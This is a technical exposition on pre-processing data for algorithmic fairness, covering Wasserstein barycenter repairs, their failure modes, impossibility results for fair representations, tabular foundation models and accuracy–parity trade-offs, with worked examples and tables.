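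Xu and Strohmer justify the use of repaired data in classification by treating every classifier as an estimator of the class probability. Support vector machines are a counterexample. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and let p be the probability of "yes". The hinge loss of a score s is max(0, 1 − Ys), which is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1. For scores between −1 and 1, the average loss is

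p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 − (2p − 1)s.

It is smallest at s = 1 if p is above 1/2 and at s = −1 if p is below 1/2. Scores outside the range from −1 to 1 do no better. A borrower who will repay with probability 0.51 thus has the same target score as one who will repay with probability 0.99. Lin showed in 2002 that support vector machines target this rule, which identifies the more likely class but not its probability.

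A support vector machine that uses only X~ still satisfies parity if X~ is independent of Z. If the repaired labels are valid yes-or-no labels and q is the barycenter prediction, training with hinge loss targets the rule that approves everyone for whom q exceeds 1/2. This rule is the most accurate fair classifier, by the theorem of Gaucher and colleagues. So a lender who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad gives up no accuracy in principle by choosing hinge loss.

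A lender who wants a different cut-off needs probabilities, and can get them by fitting a logistic curve to the machine's scores on held-out records. These probabilities are still functions of X~, so parity still holds, but they can be no more informative than the scores.

### Medians and other percentiles

A model trained with absolute loss estimates the median outcome. Like any other model, it satisfies parity if it uses only X~, but training on the repaired outcomes can make it estimate the wrong quantity.

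Suppose the scatter in the running example is skewed, so that two thirds of people fall 1 below their conditional expectation and the rest are 2 above it. The outcomes at X~ = 2.5 are as follows.

| Group | Two thirds of people: original → repaired | One third: original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → 1.5 | 3 → 6 |
| B | 4 → 2.25 | 7 → 4.5 |

The median repaired outcome over both groups is 2.25. Predicting 2.25 gives an average absolute error of 2.25 against the original outcomes, while any prediction between 3 and 4, the range of medians of the original outcomes, gives an error of 2. A practitioner who cares about absolute error and whose model will never receive Z should therefore repair the features and keep the original outcomes. The same applies to pinball loss, because the best prediction from X~ is then a percentile of the original outcomes.

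### When the model also uses Z

If a model also takes Z as an input, parity depends on the repaired outcomes, which give E(Y~|X~,Z) the same distribution in every group. The protection this gives depends on how well the model estimates that expectation.

Let e_z be the root mean squared difference between the model's predictions and E(Y~|X~,Z) in group z. Pairing each person's prediction with their own conditional expectation is one way to match the two distributions, so the Wasserstein distance between them is at most e_z. The distributions of predictions for groups A and B are therefore at most e_A + e_B apart. If e_A and e_B are both $1,000 for a salary model, this bound is $2,000.

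Models with other targets lack this protection. In the table above, a model that estimates medians and uses Z as an input would predict 1.5 for group A and 2.25 for group B, although the repaired outcomes average 3 in both. The difference is 0.75 at every value of X~, which gives a KS distance of about 0.20. More data would not reduce this difference, because it arises from the outcome maps, which stretch the scatter in group A and compress it in group B. The stronger repair, which makes the pair (X~, Y~) independent of Z, would remove the difference in medians.

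Yes-or-no outcomes are a special case, because the probability of "yes" determines the whole distribution. If that probability has the same distribution in every group, so does the more likely class, and even a support vector machine that uses Z has a fair target. But decisions are much more sensitive to error than probabilities are. Suppose the repaired probability is 0.5 for everyone, and a model estimates it as 0.51 for women and 0.49 for men. The Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores is only 0.02, but a cut-off of 1/2 approves every woman and no man.

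### Yes-or-no labels

If the outcome column must stay yes-or-no, the algorithm rounds the repaired labels at random. This works well when a repaired value v is between 0 and 1, because the random labels average to v, which keeps the conditional expectation the same.

With a single yes-or-no outcome, however, a full repair produces some values below 0 or above 1 whenever the groups' averages or spreads differ. The map multiplies a group's outcomes by s/s_z, where s_z is the standard deviation of the group's conditional expectations and s is the weighted average of s_z over groups. If the spreads differ, the group with the smallest s_z has a multiplier above 1, so its two repaired labels are more than 1 apart and cannot both lie between 0 and 1. If the spreads are equal but the averages differ, the labels stay 1 apart, and any shift pushes one of them outside that range.

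In the earlier hiring example, where 40% of women and 60% of men were hired, the repaired labels are 0.1 and 1.1 for women and −0.1 and 0.9 for men. The result depends on how the practitioner handles these labels.

| Treatment of the repaired labels | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the decimals | 50% | 50% |
| Cut off at 0 and 1, then round at random | 46% | 54% |
| Rescale each group to run from 0 to 1 | 40% | 60% |
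| Rescale both groups together, then round at random | 50% | 50% |

Rescaling each group separately restores the original labels, which undoes the repair. Rescaling both groups together adds 0.1 to every value and divides by 1.2. This preserves the repair but compresses the probabilities, so 0.8 becomes 0.75. The practitioner then has to reverse the rescaling in the model's predictions or adjust the cut-off to match.

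Keeping the decimals in the labels suits linear regression, regression forests and nearest neighbours, since they can average any numbers. Logistic loss also has the right target in principle, because it is linear in the label, so only the average label matters. But for a single record labelled 1.1, the loss falls without limit as the predicted probability approaches 1, so training a flexible network that can isolate such a record may never converge. Many classification programs also accept only class labels.

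A practitioner can avoid out-of-range values by first training a model to estimate each person's probability of "yes". The barycenter formula then averages probabilities from the different groups, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Randomly rounding it to 0 or 1 gives a valid label. But the repaired labels then depend on the quality of the first model, much as in post-processing.

A classifier that uses only X~ doesn't need repaired labels, so the simplest course is to leave them alone.

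### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables. The user supplies labelled and unlabelled records, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. TabPFN, one of the best known, learned from a very large number of synthetic data sets. It was trained with cross-entropy and outputs class probabilities, so it meets the condition for accuracy. Once the labelled records are fixed, its prediction for a new person depends only on that person's features, so the parity guarantee also applies.

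These models need some fairness intervention. TabPFN is pre-trained on synthetic data sets generated by causal models, and Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) found in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* that this kind of pre-training helps with fairness but is not enough to ensure it.

Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested several kinds of pre-processing on eight data sets. One of them, correlation removal, subtracts from each feature the part that a linear regression on the sensitive attribute predicts. It often made the predictions less fair. In predictions of income from US survey records, the gap between groups in TabPFN's rate of positive predictions nearly doubled.

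To find out why, they had the models predict the sensitive attribute itself. TabPFN was right in 64% to 91% of cases when given the original features, depending on the data set. After correlation removal, it was right in 100% of cases on all eight data sets, and a second model, TabICL, did almost exactly as well. Kenfack and colleagues conclude that correlation removal leaks the attribute it is supposed to hide.

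For example, the repaired hiring labels have the same average for women and men, but each of the four values belongs to only one group and so reveals the person's sex. The experiment doesn't contradict the parity guarantee, because the guarantee requires features that are independent of Z, and these reveal Z perfectly. It shows how much a flexible model can extract from data that pass a linear test. Affine repairs of discrete columns need proper rounding because the repaired values can otherwise reveal the group.

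Kenfack and colleagues recommend transforming only the labelled records and leaving new people's features unchanged. With this method, TabPFN's accuracy at predicting the sensitive attribute fell to between 38% and 68%, and its label predictions became fairer on the income task. But the new people's features still contain all their original information. The model predicts the attribute less accurately because the labelled and new records no longer follow the same pattern, and independence guarantees nothing then.

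Their most successful method selects records without changing their values. It trains a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute and keeps only the labelled records whose group the classifier cannot predict confidently. On the Adult census data, this reduced the gap between groups in TabPFN's rate of positive predictions from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 82.1%. Balancing the number of records from each group had little effect.

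Greater accuracy has not made foundation models fair. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) compared models on 120 tasks from US survey data and 12 from other sources. TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2 were the most accurate and among the least fair.

The same work includes a learned alternative to repaired features, a network called FairTFM that converts each record into a list of numbers, or embedding. During pre-training, a second part of the network learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding, while the training adjusts the embedding to make that harder. The user marks the sensitive attribute in the labelled records, and the network produces the embeddings without retraining. Kenfack and colleagues trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on embeddings of income data from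 Alabama. With gender as the sensitive attribute, XGBoost achieved better trade-offs with these embeddings than with the prototype representation of Zemel and colleagues, while correlation removal made XGBoost much less fair. The pattern was similar for the other models and sensitive attributes.

As Xu and Strohmer intend, one representation serves several models here, but the guarantee is weaker. A separate classifier predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUC of 0.783 from the raw features and 0.542 from the most strongly corrected embeddings, where 0.5 is chance. Another classifier might predict it more accurately from those embeddings. The formal goal also differs, since Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that is independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome. That definition corresponds to equalized odds, and a representation can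 satisfy it without giving statistical parity.

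## When repaired data lose accuracy or fail to give parity

A fair representation guarantees parity for models that use only X~, provided X~ is fully independent of Z. Accurate predictions also require the pooled records to preserve the relationship between features and outcome. The affine repair can leave X~ dependent on Z and can distort that relationship. Even a perfect repair of the feature distribution can lose accuracy.

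### Equal means and covariances are not independence

Suppose a feature X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group A, while in group B half the members have the value −1 and half have 1. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the affine repair changes nothing. But a model that uses x² can still distinguish the groups. The square is 1 for everyone in group B but below 1 for 68% of group A, so the KS distance between the groups' values of x² is 0.68. A lender who approves everyone with a square of at least 1 accepts all of group B and 32% of group A.

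A simple cut-off on x can do even worse. Suppose group A has 100 members at −0.1 and one at 10, and group B has 100 members at 0.1 and one at −10. Both groups again have mean 0 and variance 1. A cut-off at 0 approves one of the 101 people in group A and 100 of the 101 in group B. Moving the majority closer to 0 and the outlier further away can bring the KS distance arbitrarily close to 1, so equal means and variances alone put almost no limit on that distance.

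The shape of a distribution depends on its higher moments, such as the average cube or fourth power. Xu and Strohmer defend the relaxed requirement by arguing that noise in the data makes these moments too unstable to equalise reliably. They also say that K-means, which sorts records into clusters around central points, cannot separate groups with equal means and covariances. But K-means clusters also depend on the distribution's shape. In the coin example, with enough clusters, K-means would put half of group B into a narrow cluster around 1 that contains few members of group A.

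The affine repair is comparable to linear regression, which is simple, robust and easy to interpret but only approximates the conditional expectation. For strict parity, the recommended repair is the exact barycenter of the features, if overfitting and computing time are not a concern.

In the coin example, ranks are enough to find the exact barycenter. If the groups are the same size, a value of 2 in group A moves halfway towards 1, to 1.5, and a value of −0.4 moves halfway towards −1, to −0.7. The repair spreads the members of group B at 1 randomly over group A's new positive values, and those at −1 over its new negative values. The feature and its square then each have the same distribution in both groups.

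### Computing the full barycenter

Ranks do not work for several features together, and older barycenter algorithms need all the records of every group at once, which is impractical for large data sets. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, use small random batches instead. Their algorithm starts from random points and repeats three steps:

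1. Draw a batch of records from each group.
2. Match the current points with each batch at a low total cost.
3. Move each point a little in the direction that most reduces the weighted sum of squared distances to the groups.

The points gradually take on the shape of the barycenter. The method ran 2 to 50 times as fast as solvers that use all the records. The matching can use the outcome as well as the features, so records with similar outcomes tend to match. Montesuma and colleagues tested the method on domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model to data from a new source.

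Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, trains a neural network that can also move new records. One part of the network estimates which points of the barycenter match the records in each group. Another part learns the velocity (direction and speed) at which a record should move towards its match. To repair a record, the practitioner moves it according to these velocities in 100 small steps.

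Montesuma repaired four data sets with this method and several others, then trained a logistic regression on each repaired set. The tasks are to predict who has a high income (Adult, which contains census records), which defendants will not reoffend within two years (COMPAS), which customers will not default (Credit), and who has an income at or above the median (NLSY). The table gives accuracy followed by the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of positive predictions in the other groups divided by the rate in the favoured group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

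| Data set and sensitive attribute | No repair | Gradient flow | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 80.8%, 0.509 | 78.7%, 1.030 | 79.7%, 1.013 |
| COMPAS, race | 69.2%, 0.662 | 65.9%, 0.981 | 67.6%, 1.023 |
| Credit, gender | 80.8%, 0.974 | 77.0%, 0.990 | 80.8%, 0.992 |
| NLSY, gender and race | 83.7%, 0.840 | 81.0%, 0.998 | 82.4%, 1.001 |

On Adult, flow matching raised the ratio from 0.509 to 1.013 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. But the ratio's spread around its average was 0.168, compared with 0.029 for the gradient flow, so a single repair may fall far from parity. Several other neural solvers left a clear gap, and one widened it, lowering the ratio to 0.357. NLSY has four groups, and its ratio is the average of three comparisons with the favoured group, so values above and below 1 can cancel out.

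These results show that full barycenters can equalise approval rates, but the comparison leaves out the affine repair, so it doesn't show that full barycenters do this better. A flexible model would also be a harder test than logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum of the features and so cannot exploit a difference in x² unless someone adds the square as a feature. For the five features of Adult, the network has about 645,000 parameters, while the affine repair needs only five means and 15 variances and covariances per group.

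The outcome map must be affine no matter how good the feature map is. If the conditional expectations have different shapes in the two groups, a model that also uses Z can still violate parity.

### Features that mean different things in different groups

Even an exact barycenter can destroy accuracy if a feature relates to the outcome differently in each group. Suppose the groups are the same size and the feature X is standard normal in both. The outcome is X plus noise in group A and −X plus noise in group B, with noise of mean 0 and variance 0.25.

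The best predictions are X in group A and −X in group B. Both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they already satisfy parity and there is nothing to repair. The construction by Xu and Strohmer proceeds as follows:

1. The features have the same distribution in both groups, so the feature map leaves them alone and X~ = X.
2. The covariance between outcome and feature is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Squaring it and dividing by the feature's variance gives 1 in both groups, so the outcome map changes nothing either.
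3. The practitioner pools the records. Among people with X~ = x, outcomes average x in group A and −x in group B, so E(Y~|X~) = 0.

A model trained on the pooled data without Z therefore predicts 0 for everyone. Its mean squared error is 1.25, compared with 0.25 for the best predictions, although parity requires no loss of accuracy. A model that also uses Z avoids this because it can learn to predict X for one group and −X for the other.

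Changing the sign of X in group B would fix the data. The repaired feature is still normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so it is independent of Z. The outcome is the repaired feature plus noise in both groups, so a model without Z reaches the minimum error of 0.25.

The damage is worse for a small minority. If group A makes up 90% of the population, the pooled average at x is 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x. The added squared error is 0.04 in group A and 3.24 in group B. The predictions satisfy parity, but they rank the members of group B in reverse order, so a lender would approve that group's worst borrowers first. Xu and Strohmer's answer to the objection about self-fulfilling prophecies doesn't apply to these predictions, because it requires fair predictions to preserve the ranking within each group.

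Different weights in the two groups are enough to reduce accuracy, even without a reversed relationship. Suppose education and experience scores are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in both groups. Salaries depend only on education in group A and only on experience in group B, with the same strength. The repair again changes nothing, and a pooled model predicts the average of the two scores. This adds 0.5 to the mean squared error compared with the best separate predictions for each group, which already satisfy parity.

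### The missing condition in the optimality proof

Xu and Strohmer's proof of optimality relies on the lemma that when the features have a density in each group, their barycenter contains all the information in any other repair that is independent of Z. Anyone who knows a person's value in the barycenter could then work out that person's value in every such repair.

The example with opposite signs contradicts this. The barycenter feature is X itself, and the flipped feature is also independent of Z, but someone who knows that X = 1 cannot tell whether the flipped feature is 1 or −1 without knowing the person's group. The barycenter determines every other repair only when combined with Z.

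The repair reaches the optimum if people with the same repaired features have the same best fair prediction regardless of their group, as they do in the running example.

A practitioner can check the condition by training two flexible models on the repaired data to predict the repaired outcome, one with Z and one without. If the condition holds, adding Z does not improve the prediction. A clear improvement suggests that the features mean different things in different groups, or that the outcome repair has left a difference between the groups.

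Sohn and colleagues use data of this kind in their toy example. In one group the outcome is −sin(X), which falls as X rises through the group's average, plus noise. In the other it is sin(X) + 2X, which always rises with X, plus noise. They get better results in this example, but repairs that ignore the outcome are especially weak in this setting.

### Repairing the data for one task

Sohn and colleagues object to full independence because only the predictions need to be fair. Under squared loss, however, full independence adds no loss beyond that of fair prediction itself if the outcome to be predicted is known in advance. The optimal fair prediction f*(X,Z) is independent of Z, so a data set with f* as its only feature is fully independent of Z and still allows the best fair predictions. The extra loss comes from repairing features without regard to the outcome, or from limits on how far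 the repair may change them. The argument therefore supports using the outcome in the repair more strongly than it supports giving up full independence.

In their alternative, a data distributor trains a model h on the repaired data, without a fairness penalty or access to Z, and chooses the repair that minimises

L(h) + λρ(h,Z),

where L is the model's average loss, ρ is the maximal correlation between its predictions and Z, and λ sets the weight on fairness. Two further limits cap the changes to the features and the outcomes. All the pressure towards fairness falls on the data, so users can train their own models in the ordinary way.

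If the outcomes stay unchanged, a short argument shows what the repair achieves. Leaving the data alone is always an option, so the chosen repair cannot have a larger total than the original data. Writing L₀ and ρ₀ for the original values, L + λρ ≤ L₀ + λρ₀, and therefore

ρ₀ − ρ ≥ (L − L₀)/λ.

Any increase in loss must come with a reduction in dependence of at least the increase divided by λ. For example, if λ is 10 and the loss rises by 0.5, the correlation falls by at least 0.05.

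Changing the outcomes as well can make them both easier to predict and less dependent on Z. But models trained on altered outcomes are less accurate on the real ones. Sohn and colleagues recommend keeping the original outcomes when the features predict them well. When prediction is difficult, they suggest a larger λ or altered outcomes.

### What the distributor can promise to users

A user may train a different model from the distributor's. Sohn and colleagues show that the reduction in dependence for the user's model is at least the reduction for the distributor's model minus three quantities:

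- the amount by which the distributor's model depended more on Z than the user's model did on the original data;
- √(2 − 2r), where r is the maximal correlation between the two models' predictions on the repaired data;
- C/λ, where C grows with the permitted changes to the data and with the user's disadvantage in accuracy on the original data.

The second quantity makes the guarantee weak unless the models nearly agree. Suppose the original correlation with Z is 0.4 for both models, and the repair removes all of it for the distributor's model. Even if C is zero, the bound guarantees an improvement for the user only if r exceeds 0.92. At r = 0.9 the square root is 0.45, which is larger than the original correlation, so the user's model may still become fairer but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

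The result also assumes that the distributor's class of models contains every model the user might choose. A large neural network roughly meets this requirement for continuous models, because it can approximate them. The result also covers features that users compute from the repaired ones, such as squares, as long as the network can represent the combined calculation.

The models must also be Lipschitz, which means that the prediction can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the features. Decision trees, and the random forests and boosted trees built from them, violate this because their predictions jump at each split. In Sohn and colleagues' benchmarks, results generally varied less between models when boosted trees were left out.

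The theory also assumes that the distributor and the user minimise the same loss. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false in practice but expect the effect to be modest. Full independence of X~ guarantees parity without any of these assumptions. It also protects against users who predict a different outcome or deliberately search for group differences, whereas the tailored repair may leave such differences in the features.

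### When the population changes

Even full independence holds only for a particular population. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee parity for every population. They assume that the user may apply any rule to the represented data, including one chosen to discriminate.

The proof starts with any rule that approves some people and rejects others. Such a rule must approve some possible person in one group and reject some possible person in the other. In a population where everyone in the first group is like the first person and everyone in the second is like the second, the rule approves all of one group and none of the other. Only a representation that gives everyone the same value rules this out.

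Less extreme changes can also break parity. Suppose a repair gives women and men in the whole population the same distribution of X~, but a job advertisement attracts women only from the upper half of that distribution and men from all of it. A cut-off at the population median then accepts every female applicant and half the male applicants. Lechner and colleagues point out that applicants differ between universities, programmes and years, and between the branches of a bank, so the population is rarely fixed.

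The theorem describes the worst case, and small changes in the population do limited damage. If a change alters the share of people who satisfy any given condition on X~ by at most 5 percentage points within each group, no rule that uses only X~ can produce a gap in approval rates above 10 points. A change in group sizes alone does not affect parity, because parity compares rates within groups. Lechner and colleagues illustrate their argument with a representation built from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. Those numbers alone would not break parity, but it can fail if the branch's applicants from each group differ from the people in that group used to build the representation.

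New columns can break parity even in a fixed population. Lechner and colleagues show that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair while their combination is completely unfair. Suppose each record contains the results of two fair coin tosses, which always match for women and always differ for men. Each column alone has the same distribution in both groups, but together they reveal everyone's sex. A user who merges another table with the repaired data can undo the protection, even if each table was safe by itself.

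### When one representation must serve several tasks

Lechner and colleagues accept that a representation can guarantee parity for any number of tasks if the population is fixed and known. But equalized odds depends on each task's true outcomes. They prove that, outside trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow perfect predictions for both. The only substantial exception is when the groups have equal success rates in each task.

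Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan and a college wants to predict who will graduate. If the representation allows perfect predictions of both, a user can apply the graduation predictor to the lending task. Equalized odds must hold for this classifier too, so repayers must graduate at the same rate across groups, and so must defaulters. Applying the repayment predictor to the college's task shows that graduates must also repay at the same rate across groups.

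Divide each group into people who do both, only repay, only graduate, or do neither. If all four kinds of people exist in both groups, the three equalities fix the ratios between them:

- Among repayers, the ratio of "both" to "only repay" is the same in each group.
- Among graduates, the ratio of "both" to "only graduate" is the same.
- Among defaulters, the ratio of "only graduate" to "neither" is the same.

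The two groups therefore have the same proportions of all four kinds, and so the same repayment and graduation rates. One trivial exception is a pair of exactly opposite labels, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", because a perfect predictor of one also perfectly predicts the other.

Statistical parity doesn't lead to this contradiction, but it can still prevent one data set from serving two outcomes well. In the example with opposite signs, suppose a second outcome equals X plus noise in both groups. The best predictions of the first outcome are X in group A and −X in group B, while the best predictions of the second are X in both groups. Each set of predictions satisfies parity, but a representation that allowed both would reveal the group, because the two predictions agree in group A and have opposite signs in group B. Models that see only a representation independent of Z therefore can't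 make the best fair predictions of both outcomes. Xu and Strohmer's repaired data may serve many models for the same outcome, but using them for several outcomes can cause extra loss.

### Weaker guarantees

Later work avoids the impossibility results by offering weaker guarantees. *Fair Representation* (2021) aims for approximate fairness on unknown tasks. It shows that a representation can exactly satisfy seven group fairness criteria when those criteria are compatible, and it gives approximate guarantees when they conflict.

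Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, restrict the guarantee to users who want accurate classifiers. They call a data distribution ideal if the best classifier is exactly fair whatever the costs of the two kinds of mistake. With one normally distributed feature, two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity under three conditions:

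- the distance between the average "yes" and "no" cases, in standard deviations, is the same in both groups;
- the ratio between the spreads of the "yes" and "no" cases is the same;
- the share of "yes" cases is the same.

The same conditions also give statistical parity and equalized odds. Reweighing, the early method by Kamiran and Calders, already achieves the third.

For example, suppose half of each group would repay a loan. In group A, defaulters have an average score of 0 and repayers 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, the averages are 5 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 2. The averages are two standard deviations apart in both groups. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best classifier uses a cut-off of 1 for group A and 7 for group B, and approves half of each. But the scores depend strongly on group membership, Z, so a careless user who applied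 a single cut-off of 3 would approve 8% of group A and 92% of group B.

Sharma and colleagues look for the ideal distribution closest to the original data, and in one version change only the disadvantaged group. This can preserve more of the original features than enforcing full independence, but the guarantee requires an optimal classifier with access to each person's group. It does not protect against malicious or careless users.

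*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) calls fair representations futile when users care only about predictive performance and new people come from the same population as the training data. A representation contains no information beyond the original inputs, so it cannot improve on the best predictor that uses them. When the population changes, removing group information might help, because a model may have relied on a link between group and outcome that no longer exists. The paper hypothesises that the benefit depends on what caused the bias in the training data and on how much the inputs reveal about group membership.

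## Choosing a trade-off, selecting a model and tuning it

Full parity may cost more accuracy than a practitioner can accept, and an employer may not want to change every salary at once. Partial repair moves each prediction only a fraction t of the way to its place in the barycenter. If T_z is group z's transport map and y is the original prediction, the adjusted prediction is

(1 − t)y + tT_z(y).

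At t = 0 the predictions are unchanged, and at t = 1 parity holds. In the earlier salary example, a woman with a predicted salary of $42,000 and a man at the same rank with $50,000 both receive $46,800 under full repair (t = 1). Under half repair (t = 0.5), she receives $44,400 and he receives $48,400, so the gap between them falls from $8,000 to $4,000.

In *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) recommend intermediate steps so that a company can introduce fair wages gradually. They set the target as a fraction of the original unfairness, an idea they credit to Chzhen and Schreuder, so a target of 0.25 allows a quarter of it to remain. A company that closed a quarter of the gap each year would raise the woman's predicted salary by $1,200 a year for four years. The predicted wage bill stays the same at every step, as it does under full repair. Hu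 and colleagues also apply partial repair to other predictors that satisfy parity, such as one that forces university grades into a normal distribution.

### The trade-off theorem

Xu and Strohmer proved that moving towards the barycenter gives the best trade-off under squared loss, provided that Wasserstein distances measure the disparity. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- L is the root mean squared difference between a predictor and E(Y|X,Z), so L² is the squared error that the predictor adds.
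- D is the disparity. Draw two groups independently, with probabilities equal to their population shares, and take the squared Wasserstein distance between their predictions. D is the square root of the average over all such draws.
- V is the value of L under full repair.

For every predictor,

V ≤ L + D/√2.

Partial repair reaches equality, with L = tV and D = √2(1 − t)V. The best attainable combinations of L and D therefore form a straight line on a graph. This line is the Pareto frontier, where reducing either the error or the disparity increases the other.

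For a single outcome, the proof uses only the triangle inequality. At each rank, the spread of the groups' original predictions around their weighted average is at most the distance from the original to the adjusted predictions plus the spread of the adjusted predictions. Over all ranks, the original spread is V, the distance is at most L, and the adjusted predictions' spread is D/√2, so V ≤ L + D/√2. The √2 appears because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance.

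In the running example, full repair adds 2.5 to the mean squared error, so V is √2.5, or 1.58.

| Fraction t | Added squared error | Disparity D | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.68 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 1.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The line is straight in L, but practitioners usually report mean squared error, which grows with t². Half repair removes half of the disparity and adds a quarter of the error that full repair adds, while the last quarter of the repair adds 44% of that error. A practitioner who can tolerate a little disparity may therefore lose much less accuracy.

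To keep D at or below a limit d, the formulas give t = 1 − d/√(2V). In the example, a limit of 0.5 requires t = 0.78, which adds 1.51 to the squared error. A practitioner who can accept an increase of only 1 can choose t = √(1/2.5) = 0.63, which leaves a disparity of 0.82.

These formulas do not apply to other measures of disparity. In the table, the KS distance falls almost in proportion to D, but it does not always do so. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and a model predicts $50,000 for every man and $40,000 for every woman. At t = 0.9 the predictions are $45,500 and $44,500, but the KS distance is still 1, and a cut-off at $45,000 still accepts every man and no woman. An organisation that must equalise acceptance rates should measure those rates at each t.

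Xu and Strohmer state the theorem for any number of outcomes, but it can fail with several outcomes and more than two groups. Suppose there are two outcomes and three groups of equal size, and each person's predictions are a point on a circle of radius 1. Half of each group is at one point and half at the opposite point, at angles of 0° and 180° in the first group, 60° and 240° in the second, and 120° and 300° in the third. Between any two groups, the matching that moves people least moves everyone a distance of 1, so D/√2 is 0.58. But these three matchings are incompatible, because following them from 0° to 60° to 120° and back to the first group leads to 180°. Any consistent matching has to move some people further, and V is 0.75. The unadjusted predictions have L = 0, so the theorem would require 0.75 ≤ 0.58. The theorem also requires the groups to have densities, but spreading each point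 over a tiny disc meets that condition without removing the contradiction. The theorem holds for a single outcome, and for two groups with any number of outcomes.

### Partial repair before and after training

Post-processing needs only one trained model. The practitioner computes the original and the fully adjusted predictions once, then mixes them in any proportion. Xu and Strohmer criticize earlier post-processing methods for producing only the fully fair end of the frontier, but their own theorem removes most of that drawback, because mixing the two sets of predictions gives the rest of the frontier. If the groups' distributions are known, giving the adjusted predictions weight t multiplies the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' predictions by 1 − t, however good or bad the model is.

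Pre-processing moves the features and the outcomes by the same fraction t, and a new model must be trained on each version of the data. Xu and Strohmer offer this as an estimate of the frontier but don't prove that it is optimal, because their theorem compares predictors with the same information, and the information in the features changes with t. They can prove the straight line for pre-processing only when the features are already fully repaired and independent of Z, and t applies only to the outcomes.

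In the running example, linear regression on the repaired data gives different results depending on whether the model also uses Z.

| Fraction t | Without Z: added error | Without Z: D | With Z: added error | With Z: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.81 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.625 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The model with Z lies exactly on the frontier. The model without Z starts at a different point, because deleting Z already removes some disparity, but it stays close to the frontier. At a disparity of 0.83, its added error is 1.01, compared with 0.99 on the frontier.

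Other models can depart much further from the line, because partly repaired features still depend on Z. For example, if a user needs the Z column, Xu and Strohmer's algorithm can keep it and move its values a fraction t towards their mean. With women coded as 0, men as 1 and groups of equal size, the values at t = 0.9 are 0.45 and 0.55. A decision tree that splits at 0.5 still recovers everyone's group. Choosing t therefore does not determine the disparity of an arbitrary model, so the practitioner has to measure it after every training run.

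Retraining also adds noise. Xu and Strohmer trained a neural network at each of 50 values of t, and the randomness in training made the curves of error against disparity uneven. The post-processing curves were smooth because every point came from the same network. On an uneven curve, a value of t may look good only because of one lucky training run. Averaging several runs at each t would help, but one run on the law-school data took about 104 seconds, so a single curve of 50 runs takes nearly an hour and a half.

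### Comparing candidate models

Suppose a practitioner wants to choose among N candidates, such as random forests with different settings. The two approaches repeat different steps.

| Step | Pre-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute maps for features and outcomes | Once per training set | Not needed |
| Train the models | N times for every t | N times |
| Compute maps for predictions | Not needed | Once per candidate, or for the chosen model only |
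| Change t | Repair the data again and retrain | Mix the predictions again |

Cross-validation divides the records into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The repair must be recomputed from the training records each time, because the outcome maps depend on recorded outcomes, and maps computed from all the records would pass information about the test outcomes into training. Ten-fold cross-validation therefore needs ten repairs. With the affine method, these take only about eight seconds on the law-school data.

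A practitioner who trains on repaired data must also decide whether to validate against the original outcomes Y or the repaired outcomes Y~. In Xu and Strohmer's construction, Y~ is the natural choice because the model is trained to estimate E(Y~|X~).

Y is the better validation target for models that use only fully repaired features. These models all satisfy parity, so only their accuracy on real outcomes is left to compare. Validation against Y~ favours the same model as validation against Y when people with the same repaired features have the same best fair prediction regardless of group, because E(Y~|X~) then equals E(Y|X~). Otherwise, the two can favour different models. Suppose education and experience scores are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in two equally large groups. Expected salary is twice the education score in one group and equals the experience score in the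 other. Validation against Y~ favours 0.75 × education + 0.75 × experience, while validation against Y favours education + 0.5 × experience. The second model's mean squared error on real salaries is lower by 0.125.

For models that also use Z, validating against Y is dangerous because it favors candidates that undo the repair. In the running example, suppose the outcomes scatter around their conditional expectation with a variance of 1. Against Y, the unadjusted predictions have a mean squared error of 1 and the fair predictions have one of 3.5. Against Y~, the errors are 3.9 and 1.4, so validation selects the fair predictions. The practitioner should therefore select on Y~ and use Y only to report the error to expect in practice.

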